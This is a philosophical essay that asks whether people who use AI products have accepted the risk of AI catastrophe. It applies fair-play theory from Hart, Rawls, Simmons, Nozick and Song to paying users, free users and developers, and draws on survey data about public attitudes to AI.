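If he stops riding, he avoids nearly all of the risk. So if he knows the odds and carries on, riding must be worth at least $10,000 a year to him, and we can fairly say he finds the risk acceptable.

Suppose that Ruth, the translator with the $20 subscription, values her life as Omar does, that her chatbot is worth $1,000 a year to her after she has paid for it, and that AI has a 1% chance of killing her this year. That risk is as bad for her as losing $100,000. Since she keeps an account worth only $1,000 to her, someone who applied Omar's reasoning to her would conclude that she thinks the risk is far below 1% or cares very little about dying.

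But cancelling would not save her $100,000. Even if the whole risk came from the money of 100 million subscribers who each paid the same amount, and fell in proportion when one left, Ruth's departure would remove one hundred-millionth of it.

| Chance that AI kills Ruth this year | Cost of that risk to her | What she saves by cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.001 cents |
| 1% | $100,000 | 0.1 cents |
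| 10% | $1 million | 1 cent |
| 50% | $5 million | 5 cents |

Even if AI were certain to kill her, cancelling would be worth only 10 cents to her. In general, keeping the account is in her interest whenever

B > V × d,

where B is the yearly benefit of the chatbot after its price, V is the value she puts on her life, and d is the amount by which cancelling lowers her chance of dying. The total risk does not appear in the formula. Ruth would keep her account if she thought the risk trivial and also if she thought it monstrous, so nobody can tell from the account which of these she thinks.

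A vote on closing every chatbot account in the world would show more about whether Ruth is willing to run the risk. If closing them all would remove the 1% risk completely, she would be giving up $1,000 to avoid a loss of $100,000. She would have good reason to vote yes and to keep using her chatbot until the votes were in. Doing both would be consistent, just as a commuter can drive through a smoggy city every day and vote to ban cars from the centre. If he left his own car at home, he would lose an hour and the air would be no cleaner.

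This reasoning counts only the danger to Ruth. Her share of the danger to everyone came to 0.8 expected deaths a year on the invented figures used earlier to test whether one subscription matters. If she believed that, and cared about strangers as much as about herself, she would cancel. Staying might therefore show that she cares less about strangers than about herself, as almost everyone does. People who could save lives by giving more to charity usually keep most of their money, but that doesn't mean they find the deaths acceptable. Few users are likely to have made such an estimate anyway, and the acceptance claim is mainly about the risks users have taken on for themselves.

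Using an AI product does show something about a person's willingness to run risks that end when use ends. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most American adults think AI will put their personal information at risk. If Ruth agrees but keeps pasting her clients' letters into the chatbot without being under pressure to, she evidently thinks the convenience is worth the risk, since she could protect any letter by translating it herself.

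Not using AI products doesn't show unwillingness to run the risk either. A retired neighbour of Ruth's who has never opened an account might think catastrophe very unlikely but have no use for a chatbot. We can learn as little about the acceptable level of risk from her lack of an account as from Ruth's subscription.

### What surveys show about users

Because behaviour shows so little about people's willingness to run a risk, it makes sense to ask them directly, as Fischhoff and his colleagues did. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 about their use of chatbots and their views of AI's effects. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40% expected a negative one.

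In the survey, 49% of adults use chatbots and 16% expect AI to be good for society on the whole. Even if all of these optimists used chatbots, they would make up only about a third of users (16 ÷ 49). At least two thirds of users, then, do not expect this. Some of them may expect the good and bad effects to balance, or may have no opinion, but they use the technology without endorsing where it is going.

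Majorities in the same survey think that AI is advancing too quickly. That doesn't establish much about users, because about half the sample never use chatbots and could account for most of those answers. Changes over time are more suggestive. Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that between 2021 and 2026 the share who were more concerned rose from 37% to 52%, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. The 2026 figures come from 3,488 adults surveyed in late June.

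Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that even young people are becoming more worried and less excited about AI, although most people who avoid chatbots are 50 or older. This suggests that people didn't take up chatbots because they had become comfortable with AI, since concern should then have fallen as use spread.

People who worry about AI in daily life are not necessarily worried about catastrophe. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent…* describes a survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted by YouGov for Anthropic in late 2025, in which job loss was the leading fear. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports on chatbot use and views of AI safety among more than 10,000 Americans. Those who called AI unsafe mainly cited, in their own words, inaccurate information, malicious use, and too little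 control and regulation. Malicious use and lack of control could both lead to catastrophe, but these answers could also refer to lesser harms, such as fraud using a cloned voice.

YouGov asked a more relevant question, whether people were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Of the Americans it surveyed, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Among those who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were, so familiarity with the industry does not seem to reassure people much. However, the question was about "a technology," and some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

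The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for awareness of such dangers, surveys people without first suggesting AI as a threat. It asks them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, and counts those who mention AI, robots or computers. The count misses anyone who would have put AI fourth, but it indicates whether people connect AI with extinction without prompting. If a user has never made that connection, her use of a chatbot can't express an attitude to the danger.

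None of this proves that users would refuse the risk if they had the choice. People who are afraid of flying still board planes, and a user may be seriously worried about AI and still think a cure for cancer is worth the risk. Curing disease was the most popular hope in the survey for Anthropic. To find out, researchers would have to present the trade-off to users, as Fischhoff's instructions did. They could ask, for example, whether users would accept slower progress and a more expensive chatbot in return for halving the risk of catastrophe.

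### Professionals who want faster development

The inference looks much stronger for some people in the industry. Consider Daniel, a software engineer who uses AI agents all day. He has read the expert surveys, puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and campaigns for governments to speed AI up. Neither ignorance nor pressure can explain this. He also can't say he is only making the best of a danger he can't affect, because his campaign is meant to affect it.

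Some experts want AI to progress faster. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace than the current one, and about 35% chose a slower one. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers who want faster progress may not be the same ones who see a large risk, but it would be surprising if no one belonged to both groups.

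Many experts who favour faster AI progress probably think the risk of catastrophe is small. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. A researcher can worry more about something else and still take extinction seriously. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and wants faster progress has accepted a risk of that size. If the true figure is 5%, she has misjudged the risk, and it would be odd to say she accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe.

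Daniel does believe in the 5%, so what he accepts depends on why he wants AI developed quickly. If he is seriously ill and hopes that AI will find a treatment in time, he has weighed the risk against the benefit and chosen to run it. If he wants American companies to hurry because he expects China to build the same systems anyway, he may think the risk is unavoidable and only want to influence who controls the technology. He might gladly support a treaty that slowed both countries down. In that case his campaigning is like Ruth's subscription, a sensible response to a risk he thinks he can't remove.

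Even in Daniel's case, the most favourable one, using AI shows little about willingness to run the risk. His use suggests that he is sincere about the benefits and knows what current systems can do. But if he gave up his agents and went on campaigning, he would still accept a 5% risk. A colleague uses the same agents for just as many hours, because their employer expects it, and would vote for a worldwide pause.

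## Whether AI companies and their users form a cooperative scheme

Whether the principle of fairness applies to Ruth, Omar or Daniel depends on whether other people have made sacrifices in a scheme that benefits them, not on what they think of the risk. If AI companies and their users are not running such a scheme together, the work of Hart and Rawls doesn't support the acceptance claim, however much people enjoy the products.

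In *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, Tosi (2018) keeps Rawls's requirements of justice, benefit, sacrifice and acceptance, and adds Hart's requirement that the scheme has rules. We will assume for now that users accept the benefits of AI, and consider the other four requirements.

For Tosi, a habit becomes a rule only when people recognise it as one and think it right to criticise anyone who breaks it. The main example is a train service where passengers should buy a ticket from a machine but nobody checks. A man who boards without buying one hasn't really agreed to pay, but he still wrongs the other passengers, because their fares keep the trains running. Under the rule, he owes them the fare. He can't pick up litter on the platform instead, just as someone who has signed a contract can't substitute a different service of equal value.

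Tosi finds no breach of fair play where there is no rule. Someone who listens to public radio every day and never donates is a free rider, but no rule requires listeners to give. Simmons thinks a scheme could share its burdens fairly without fixed rules, but he insists on a shared understanding. He thinks there is no cooperative scheme where there is "no consciousness of cooperation, no common plan or purpose." For example, a café and a bookshop on the same street may send each other customers for years without either owing the other anything.

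On Tosi's version, members owe what the rules require, so users would be obliged to put up with catastrophic risk only if some rule required it. The companies' terms of service contain no such rule. A defender of the acceptance claim would do better to follow Simmons and argue that bearing the risk is part of a user's fair share even if no written rule requires it.

### Paying customers

Simmons observes that even in democracies, people commonly regard the benefits of government as "purchased (with taxes) from a central authority" rather than as the result of their fellow citizens' cooperation. If they feel indebted to anyone, it is to the government. He takes this as a reason to doubt that most citizens have accepted the benefits in the sense the principle of fair play requires.

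Citizens could be wrong to think they purchase government benefits with their taxes, because nobody chooses how much tax to pay, and what people pay has little to do with what they get. But when Ruth pays $20 a month for a chatbot, she is purchasing it. She chose the product, knows the price, and can cancel.

The people on each side of this transaction make sacrifices in exchange for something. Engineers work long hours for salaries, investors risk their money in the hope of a profit, and Ruth pays $20 for her translations. A baker who gets up at four in the morning also makes a sacrifice, but a customer who has paid for the loaf owes him nothing more.

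A defender could reply that train passengers are customers too. Tosi thinks they can owe the fare both to the company, because they agreed to pay it, and to the other passengers, as a matter of fair play. Similarly, subscribers might form a scheme among themselves, since together they pay for computers that none of them could afford alone. This is somewhat plausible. If Ruth gave her password to three friends, against the company's terms, the friends would be using a service that other people's fees keep running. But the friends would owe those people the price of a subscription, and Ruth has already paid for hers.

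The defender might then say that Ruth can't accept only the part of the scheme she likes. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whose example Tosi discusses, imagines a sinking lifeboat whose passengers choose Bob to make a plan. Bob tells everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves, and pay $50 to Sally, who helped get Bob elected. Huemer thinks fairness requires the passengers only to bail. Tosi disagrees, because people who can't agree on what works may have to accept one another's useless rules before anyone will bail. By the same reasoning, Ruth might have to accept the company's research on more powerful models even if she thinks her translations don't need it.

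But Bob announced his plan to everyone, and most of the passengers carried it out. An AI company has announced a price and some conditions of use. Ruth can pay the price and follow the conditions while calling for the research to stop, and the other subscribers would have no grounds to accuse her of cheating them.

An AI company may lose money on heavy users, who then get more than they pay for. Its investors bear that loss to win customers and make a profit later, so these users do them no wrong, just as a shopper does a supermarket no wrong by buying only the discounted milk.

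### Free accounts

Ruth's brother has a free account. Suppose it shows him adverts and the company trains new models on his conversations. If he knows this, he too is giving the company something in return, his attention and his data, much as people sit through adverts to watch commercial television. If the terms let him opt out of training and he does, he is only using an option the company gave him. He would resemble the man on the train only if he broke a rule, for example by blocking the adverts when the terms forbid it. Even then, he would owe the company some attention or a fee.

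Some people give AI companies their data in exchange for a service without much choice. Bozenhard (2026) points out in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* that Meta trains AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and that users in many countries have no practical way to opt out. An artist who needs Instagram to find buyers must let Meta use her pictures or give up her audience. This is hard to call a fair exchange. But if the artist has given up more than she should have, the company owes her rather than the other way around.

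If a company asks for neither data nor attention, a free account is a gift or a free sample. Tosi argues that no rule requires people to repay a gift, since a gift that had to be repaid would be an imposition. Gratitude might be appropriate, but failing to show it isn't free riding.

### Users who help to train the models

Users whose conversations improve the models are more plausibly cooperating. Suppose Ruth corrects her chatbot's mistakes with Portuguese idioms and lets the company train on the corrections. She gives up some time and privacy, the next model translates better for everyone, and she benefits from the corrections of thousands of other people. A user who opts out of training gets the better model without contributing to it, which looks like free riding.

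On Tosi's account, opting out isn't a breach of fair play, because the terms allow it. Simmons would ask whether users see themselves as working together, and most probably don't. They want a good translation or a recipe, and any contribution to the next model is a by-product.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Dagger and Samantha Besson defend the principle against this kind of objection by arguing that Simmons draws too sharp a line between passively receiving benefits and knowingly accepting them. Many people fall in between, taking an active part in a practice without being fully aware that they are taking on an obligation to do their share. A commuter who stands on the right of an escalator so that others can walk past has probably never thought of this as a cooperative scheme. But if he walks up the left side whenever he is late, he can hardly claim the right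 to block it when he is tired.

Dagger and Besson seem to be right about cases like this, so Ruth can't escape an obligation just by thinking of herself as a customer. But the obligation still requires a practice for her to take part in. On the escalator, people make room for one another directly, whereas Ruth's corrections go to a company, which decides what to do with them and sells the result back to her.

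*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an alternative in which the participants in an AI institution make its decisions collectively. If Ruth and 499 other translators pooled their corrections, trained their own model and voted on its rules, they would have a cooperative scheme by anyone's definition. A member who used the model without contributing would owe the others some work, even if she had never thought about her membership.

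The encyclopedia also discusses whether a state could survive if its members saw one another only as purchasers of government services, who obey the law because they fear punishment. If it couldn't, that would be some evidence that states depend on cooperation whether or not citizens notice it. But an AI company could survive even if all its customers saw themselves only as purchasers. Dagger's reply therefore supports calling the state a cooperative scheme much more strongly than it supports calling an AI company and its users one.

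Even if users who supply training data form a cooperative scheme, they would owe one another only data. A user who supplies corrections does not owe it to the others to accept a risk of extinction.

### A society that tolerates a risky technology

Perhaps the scheme includes the whole public, not just a company and its users. Societies tolerate cars, even though they kill many people, because nearly everyone gains from transport. On this view, the public is now doing the same with AI. Everyone bears some risk and gains from better medicine and cheaper services, and anyone who takes the gains while objecting to the risk is refusing to do her part.

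Road traffic is a cooperative scheme because drivers restrain themselves. They stop at red lights, stay sober and keep to one side of the road, and those who do so can demand the same of others. A pedestrian who lives beside a busy road is exposed to danger, but being exposed isn't something she does for the drivers. Hart's principle is about people who restrict their own liberty. Most people who "tolerate" AI have not restricted theirs. They have only failed to stop AI, which few of them could have done.

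Simmons's doubts about common purpose also apply here. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks modern states are too large and impersonal to count as cooperative enterprises. A state at least has common rules for matters such as national defence, but the people exposed to catastrophic AI risk live in every country and have no common rules about it. Many don't want the technology to develop the way it is developing.

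Some people do make sacrifices for AI. Translators lose work to it, and taxpayers may have to pay for new power lines to supply data centres. If society as a whole is a scheme for developing AI, those who gain from it owe these people something, perhaps compensation or retraining. The developers gain the most, so they would owe among the most, and they could hardly claim that everyone else owes it to them to bear a share of the risk.

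The encyclopedia notes that someone with an obligation of fair play to the members of a scheme may still try to transform it, possibly even through civil disobedience. A driver who obeys the speed limit can campaign for a lower one. Ruth could obey every law on AI, pay the taxes that support it, and still demand that developers take fewer risks.

### Whether unjust schemes can bind anyone

Even if one of these groups is a cooperative scheme, its developers may wrong people by exposing them to catastrophic risk without permission. Rawls held that only a just scheme can create obligations, while Simmons holds that unjust ones sometimes do. Meketa (2015), in *Honor Among (the Beneficiaries of) Thieves*, criticizes traditional accounts of fair play for saying little about obligations within morally problematic schemes.

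One possible defence of Rawls's condition is that nobody can have an obligation to support immoral ends. Simmons answers that immoral ends are a reason to work against a scheme, but have nothing to do with whether its members treat one another fairly. He also points out that Rawls's thought about unfair shares excuses only the members whom an unjust scheme short-changes.

Simmons thinks burdens should be proportional to benefits, so he thinks it fair for the people an unjust scheme favours to carry heavy burdens. Suppose Ruth gains $1,000 a year from AI and the founder of an AI company gains $1 billion. If they belong to the same scheme, the founder's share of its burdens should be a million times as large as hers.

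Philosophers also disagree about how just a scheme must be to meet Rawls's condition. Some think any injustice cancels the obligation. Most, according to Tosi, require only that the scheme be reasonably just, and Rawls wrote passages that support each view. On the more common view, a few unfair clauses in the terms of service would not fully release Ruth from her obligation, but wrongly exposing billions of people to a risk of death surely would.

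For anyone who accepts Rawls's condition, the acceptance claim is circular. The claim is that developers may impose the risk because users have an obligation to bear it. But users have that obligation only if the scheme is just, and the scheme is just only if developers may impose the risk. A defender would need a separate argument that imposing the risk is permissible, and that argument would make the appeal to users' obligations unnecessary.

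Simmons's view avoids the circle, but it allows only that members of an unjust scheme can owe something to *one another*. If three people rob a bank and one runs off with all the money, the other two may fairly complain of unfairness, but the bank has just as much reason to complain as before. Likewise, whatever Ruth owes other users can't justify exposing her retired neighbour, who has never opened an account, to AI's risks.

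Tosi thinks the same puzzle arises for consent. If Jones pays a hitman who then refuses to kill the victim, has the hitman wronged Jones? Perhaps a contract for murder creates no obligation, or perhaps it creates a weak one that the duty not to murder easily overrides. Either way, the hitman must not kill. Rawls's and Simmons's views differ in much the same way when applied to AI, and neither would require users to go along with a grave enough wrong.

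### What developers owe

The principle also applies to the companies, which look much more like free riders than their customers do. Avila (2025) points out in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that generative AI would not exist without the forums, encyclopedia pages, open-source code and scientific papers that people have made freely available. Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that this material accounts for most of the models' value, and calls AI companies "incomparable defectors" from the commons. The leading companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars. Williams estimates that the people who made the material can currently expect a few billion at most, mainly from the roughly $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a lawsuit over books.

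Parts of this commons meet Tosi's conditions better than any group of chatbot users does. Wikipedia's editors and many open-source programmers work without pay for a shared purpose, and their projects have rules. The GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence, lets anyone use and adapt a program but requires any adapted version to carry the same licence. A company that built a commercial program from such code and barred others from adapting it would break a rule that the other contributors had kept.

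It is less clear whether training a model on the code breaks the rule. The newsletter writer Molly White notes that AI companies have also trained on work whose owners reserved all rights, so stricter licences may not help, and American courts may well find the training lawful. Much of the internet also has no such rules. People who post restaurant reviews rarely ask their readers for anything in return, so a company that trains on the reviews is in the same position as the public radio listener.

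In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a broader argument, describing science as a cooperative practice lasting many generations, with a norm that those who draw on the common pool of knowledge should add to it. Nozick would object that people don't have to pay for public goods they merely happen to benefit from. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers don't benefit passively, because they make an enormous, deliberate effort to turn public knowledge into commercial products. I think this reply is the strongest part of their case.

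They also consider the reply that developers, born into a world full of knowledge, never chose to join this practice. They answer that anyone who benefits greatly from a practice that serves the common good becomes part of it. Simmons would reject this answer for the same reason he rejects it for citizens, but the answer is unnecessary because developers use the knowledge deliberately.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that developers owe material benefits to everyone in the world. The contributors to AI include teachers, miners and taxpayers as well as scientists, and nobody can trace who contributed what. Wages and taxes repay some of them, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think not widely or fairly enough. The step from "very many people contributed" to "everyone is owed something" is open to doubt, and they concede that it may need a further premise, such as humanity's common ownership of natural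 resources. They think the practical case for including everyone is strong even without one. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares AI to a public library and argues that models trained on public knowledge should not be available only to those who can pay.

Developers can answer that they already give a great deal back, including free chatbots and new mathematical results. Williams accepts that AI produces valuable work, and considers a comparison with companies that sell fertiliser to farmers. Williams objects that most scholars don't work for profit, while AI companies are seeking fortunes. That isn't decisive, because a fertiliser company can get rich and still leave farmers better off. Williams's stronger complaint is that machine-written submissions are overwhelming the volunteers who maintain the commons. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions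 written using language models. *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, however, presents an economic model in which AI contributions encourage people to make more demanding ones, so that overall quality rises. The model shows only that this is possible, and volunteers are already struggling.

A company could also pay for its data. If Ruth owes the company nothing more once she has paid her $20, then a company that pays a writer a licence fee ought to owe the writer nothing more. The fee may be too low, however, because AI companies with few competitors can push the price of human work below the socially optimal level even when creators clearly own it (*Market Design for AI*, 2026). Much of the training data was also never bought. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, argues that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. If that is right, the companies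 should be charged with theft rather than free riding. Someone who steals the pump from the village well has to give it back, and working nine hours a year would not make up for the theft.

Companies may also benefit from their rivals' caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes free riders who fail to contribute resources from those who fail to show restraint. If one laboratory spends six months testing a model for dangerous abilities while a competitor releases a similar model immediately, the competitor wins customers. It also benefits if the first laboratory's care prevents an accident that would have turned the public against the whole industry.

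There is some evidence that AI companies restrain themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi speculates that Anthropic may have held back a model partly to avoid speeding up its competitors, though the model may also have been too specialised to sell.

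But these are mostly rules that each company writes for itself, so a competitor that moves faster doesn't break them. If several companies adopted common limits and kept to them, they would have something close to Hart's joint enterprise. A company that joined and then took advantage of the others' delays would owe them the same tests and delays.

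## Benefits people seek and benefits thrust on them

Even if AI development were a cooperative scheme, many of the people who benefit from it never asked to. AI appears in their search results and office software whether or not they want it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, argued that people can't acquire obligations merely by receiving benefits they didn't ask for, and he rejected the principle of fairness because it seemed to imply that they could.

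### Nozick's examples

Imagine that some of your neighbours find a public address system and decide to use it to entertain the neighbourhood. They post a list that gives each of the 365 adults there, including you, one day of the year, though anyone can easily swap. On your day you are to play records, read out the news and tell amusing stories. For 138 days everyone does their part, and you sometimes open your window to enjoy the music or chuckle at a story. When your turn comes, do you have to give up the day?

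Nozick thinks you don't, and he raises several objections to the principle. One is that the benefit may be worth less to you than what you give up for it. He suggests that the principle should at least require each person's benefit to outweigh the burden of doing their share, and points out that enjoying the broadcasts isn't enough to meet this condition. You might enjoy them but know from the start that you would rather spend a free day hiking than hear them all year.

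Even if the broadcasts are barely worth a day of your time, your neighbours may value them far more. Say they are worth $110 a year to you and $1,000 to the woman next door, and that each of you values a free day at $100. For the same day's work, your net gain is $10 and hers is $900. Nozick doubts that the person who gains least should have to do as much as everyone else.

You may also refuse to contribute to a scheme because you prefer a different one. Nozick imagines neighbours who read philosophy over the radio when you would like them to read the Talmud. Given that they won't, you may admit that the philosophy is worth your cooperation. But you are trying to change their minds, and taking your turn would make their programme harder to replace. Some critics of AI are in a similar position. Someone who wants researchers to build specialised medical tools might find a general chatbot worth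 having, yet refuse to support its development because that work draws money and talent away from the medical tools.

Nozick's last objection doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. If a man throws books into your house, he can't take money from you to pay for them, even if you have nothing better to spend it on. His claim is weaker still if he gains from the throwing, perhaps because it is his favourite exercise. He has no better claim if he can't afford to continue without your money. By the same reasoning, an AI company that loses money on features nobody requested can't claim that its users owe it for the loss. A group has no more right to do this than one person has. If your neighbours take turns sweeping the street, Nozick doesn't think you have to take a turn too, or avoid enjoying the clean street so as not to be a free rider. George Klosko complains that these goods are fairly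 trivial, but Nozick's objection, if it is sound, would apply to important goods as well.

### How accepting differs from receiving

Simmons agrees that people owe nothing for books thrown into their houses, but he doesn't think this refutes the principle. He answers the point about unequal gains by saying that burdens should be proportional to benefits, so a lukewarm listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half. His main answer is that Nozick's listener is an innocent bystander. The neighbours built the scheme around him, and he did nothing to make anyone think he wanted to join.

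Simmons interprets the principle as covering only participants. If a woman belongs to a scheme that greatly increases her income, she may buy her relatives expensive presents. They then benefit from the scheme too, but it would be absurd to ask them to do some of its work.

People become participants by accepting the benefits, not by living in the neighbourhood, and Simmons uses another example to show that they can accept benefits without consenting to anything. The water in a neighbourhood's pipes has started to taste unpleasant and look yellowish. At a meeting, residents vote to dig a public well, which they will pay for and maintain. One of them, Jones, angrily announces that he wants nothing to do with it, and he contributes nothing. Once the well is working, he begins to envy his neighbours, so every night he takes some water home, knowing that nobody will miss it.

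Jones plainly refused his consent, but he still owes his neighbours a share of the upkeep because he went out of his way to get what they had worked for. Nozick's objection about the books doesn't apply here, since nobody thrust the water on Jones.

Simmons concludes that a person accepts a benefit either by trying to get it and succeeding, as Jones does, or by taking it "willingly and knowingly." People merely receive benefits that they resist, that they get unknowingly, or that reach them in ways they can't control.

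You could avoid the broadcasts by staying indoors with the windows closed, but only at considerable inconvenience. Simmons calls benefits of this kind *open*. If the neighbours had instead put on live entertainment in a rented hall in the middle of town, the benefit would be *readily available*, because you could easily avoid it and would normally have to seek it out. The police provide both kinds. Their patrols are an open benefit to everyone in the area, and someone who asks them to watch her house while she is away gets a readily available one.

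Getting a readily available benefit takes some effort, so a person who gets one has almost always accepted it. With an open benefit, whether she has accepted it depends on her attitudes and beliefs. She takes it willingly only if she doesn't think that others forced it on her or that it isn't worth what she must do in return. She takes it knowingly only if she understands that a cooperative scheme provides it.

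### What the condition costs the principle

These requirements exempt some people who look like free riders. In another of Simmons's examples, residents set out to beautify their neighbourhood. Home owners look after their own yards and work on community property at weekends, while tenants do only the community work. Two tenants refuse. Oscar hates neat yards, so the others can hardly accuse him of enjoying their work for nothing. Willie likes a neat neighbourhood as much as anyone, but he values his spare time more and makes it clear that he would rather live somewhere ugly than join in.

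Simmons admits that most people would call Willie a free rider, but he thinks they are wrong. He compares Willie with Sam, a salesman who works in the neighbourhood for eight hours a day and enjoys its beauty. Willie is away at work all day, so he gets no more pleasure from it than Sam does. If the residents' council made Sam an honorary member and then told him to do yard work, everyone would laugh. The council made Willie a member in much the same way, by voting to include tenants, and he has done no more than Sam to join the scheme.

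A critic could reply that Willie chose to live there, whereas Sam only works there. But Sam may have chosen his job as freely as Willie chose his flat, and someone who rents a flat because it is cheap hasn't asked anybody to plant flowers outside it. The comparison seems to hold, but it means the principle applies to far fewer cases. Hart and Rawls wanted it to cover large public schemes, whose benefits are mostly open. Simmons thinks it gives at most a handful of people in a handful of countries a duty to obey the law, and he concedes that this may be exactly the result Nozick wanted.

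Defenders of the acceptance claim have to choose between the two versions of the principle. If merely receiving a benefit were enough, they could apply the claim to nearly everyone, but they would also have to say that Sam must weed the flowerbeds. Requiring acceptance makes the principle more plausible but means the claim applies to fewer people.

### Song's defence of acceptance

Many philosophers who write about fairness think people can have an obligation without accepting the benefit, partly because requiring acceptance excuses too many people. *Fairness, Benefits, and Voluntary Acceptance* (Edward Song, 2023) defends the requirement. For Song, whether someone willingly accepts a benefit depends on how they would answer the question "Do you want this good at this price?" Suppose that residents start a neighbourhood watch and ask everyone to patrol one evening a month. A woman who already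 has an elaborate alarm system may be slightly safer because of the patrols, but if she would sincerely prefer to do without them, she owes nothing on Song's view.

One objection is that people could escape their obligations by being ignorant or irrational. A neighbour might suspect there are patrols and refuse to read the notices on her door in case they oblige her to join. Song replies, following Simmons, that ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault. Someone who hits a passer-by with a door may be blameless if he didn't know anyone was there, but not if he flung it open recklessly. So an AI user couldn't escape an obligation by choosing not to learn who made her chatbot possible.

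Irrational beliefs are harder to deal with. Richard Arneson imagines a racist who rejects a scheme because it gives black and white members the same terms. *Acceptance, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Song 2012) held that such a person's beliefs are odious but he doesn't act unfairly, since he sincerely doesn't want the benefits on those terms. The later article allows that he might have an obligation if he is to blame for his beliefs.

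Critics also offer cases in which someone seems to act unfairly without having accepted anything. In an example from Garrett Cullity, pollution from fishing boats threatens the catch in a lake. Every fisherman but one agrees to stop polluting and to help maintain the lake. The last one carries on as before and tells the others to find another lake if they don't want to benefit him. Song thinks this fisherman looks unfair only because it is hard to believe that he doesn't want clean water.

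Song then changes the example to make the refusal sincere. Toxic algae have spread through a village's lake, and the only filter that works is a membrane from cows' stomachs. The villagers spend one day a month butchering cows to make the filters. A vegetarian villager regards this as murder and would rather drink the polluted water, but she has to drink the filtered water because there is no other lake. The filters benefit her health, but it doesn't seem unfair of her to stay away from the butchering.

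The fisherman may also be wrong to keep polluting other people's water. Song makes a similar distinction about masks in a pandemic. A person who sincerely doesn't want the protection masks give isn't unfair to go without one, but others can still criticise her for putting them at risk. Someone who turns down a chatbot and objects to the dangers of AI is more like the vegetarian than the fisherman, because her refusal endangers nobody.

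The vegetarian's case is also a problem for the view that receiving a benefit is enough. Her health has improved but her conscience has been offended, and it is hard to see how anyone could decide whether she is better off overall without asking what she wants. So even whether a person has benefited from a scheme seems to depend on her own attitude to it. This argument is strongest when a benefit comes with something the person objects to, and less convincing when nearly everybody needs the good and the share of the work is small.

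Song's earlier article gives another reason to think that acceptance matters. The obligations of people who go out of their way to use an excludable good are rarely disputed, while those of people who merely live near a public good are disputed a great deal. If receiving the benefit were all that counted, the two cases should be equally clear.

The question about price does create a problem for excludable goods. Song describes a group of parents who take turns looking after one another's children in a park, and a mother who drops hers off every morning but never takes a turn. Suppose she would rather keep her children at home than take a turn. Then she doesn't want the childcare if she has to help in return, and by that test she hasn't accepted it, which can't be right. Simmons also counts a benefit as accepted if someone tried to get it and succeeded, as she did. Song calls this second test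 superfluous, but it seems necessary here. If the mother isn't willing to help in return for childcare she can easily do without, she should do without it.

The number of people the requirement excuses depends on what they want. Song thinks Simmons underestimated how many citizens willingly accept what their governments provide. In one American study, more than 95% of respondents agreed that the American form of government was still the best for them. In surveys between 1972 and 2006, 95.7% thought it at least somewhat important to vote. Song admits that supporting a system is different from accepting its benefits, but finds it hard to imagine people taking such pride in a system whose benefits they rejected.

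The same method gives a very different result for AI, since few Americans in Pew's 2026 survey expected it to be good for society. Some of the others may still welcome particular things AI does for them. But a defender of the acceptance claim can't assume, as Song does about government, that general approval shows the public has accepted the open benefits.

### AI features nobody asked for

What people think they are getting also matters. If Jones had mistaken the well for a natural spring, he would have accepted the water as a gift of nature, not as the result of his neighbours' work. AI users can likewise accept a benefit under one description but not another.

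Ruth's retired neighbour has never opened a chatbot account. When she looks up how to remove a wine stain, she wants a list of websites, but Google also shows her a summary written by AI. Bekele (2025), in *Not everyone wants to use AI*, gives these summaries as an example of how hard it has become to opt out. She could scroll past the summary or change to another search engine, so it is easier to avoid than a police patrol. Still, if she reads it because it is at the top of the page, she is like the listener who hears music through an open window. It would be unreasonable to insist that she look away, just as it would be unreasonable to tell Nozick's pedestrian to imagine dirt on a swept street.

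For some people, the summary may not be a benefit. James Brusseau, a philosophy professor who spoke to Bekele, recalls that half the time he used to work down the search results and find a different way of thinking about his idea. He isn't sure the gain in efficiency will be worth losing such discoveries.

Suppose, though, that the neighbour comes to like the summaries and starts choosing Google because of them. She then takes them willingly and knows that AI produces them. But she accepts them as quick answers from a free search service, and has probably never considered that anyone made sacrifices to provide them and might expect something from her in return.

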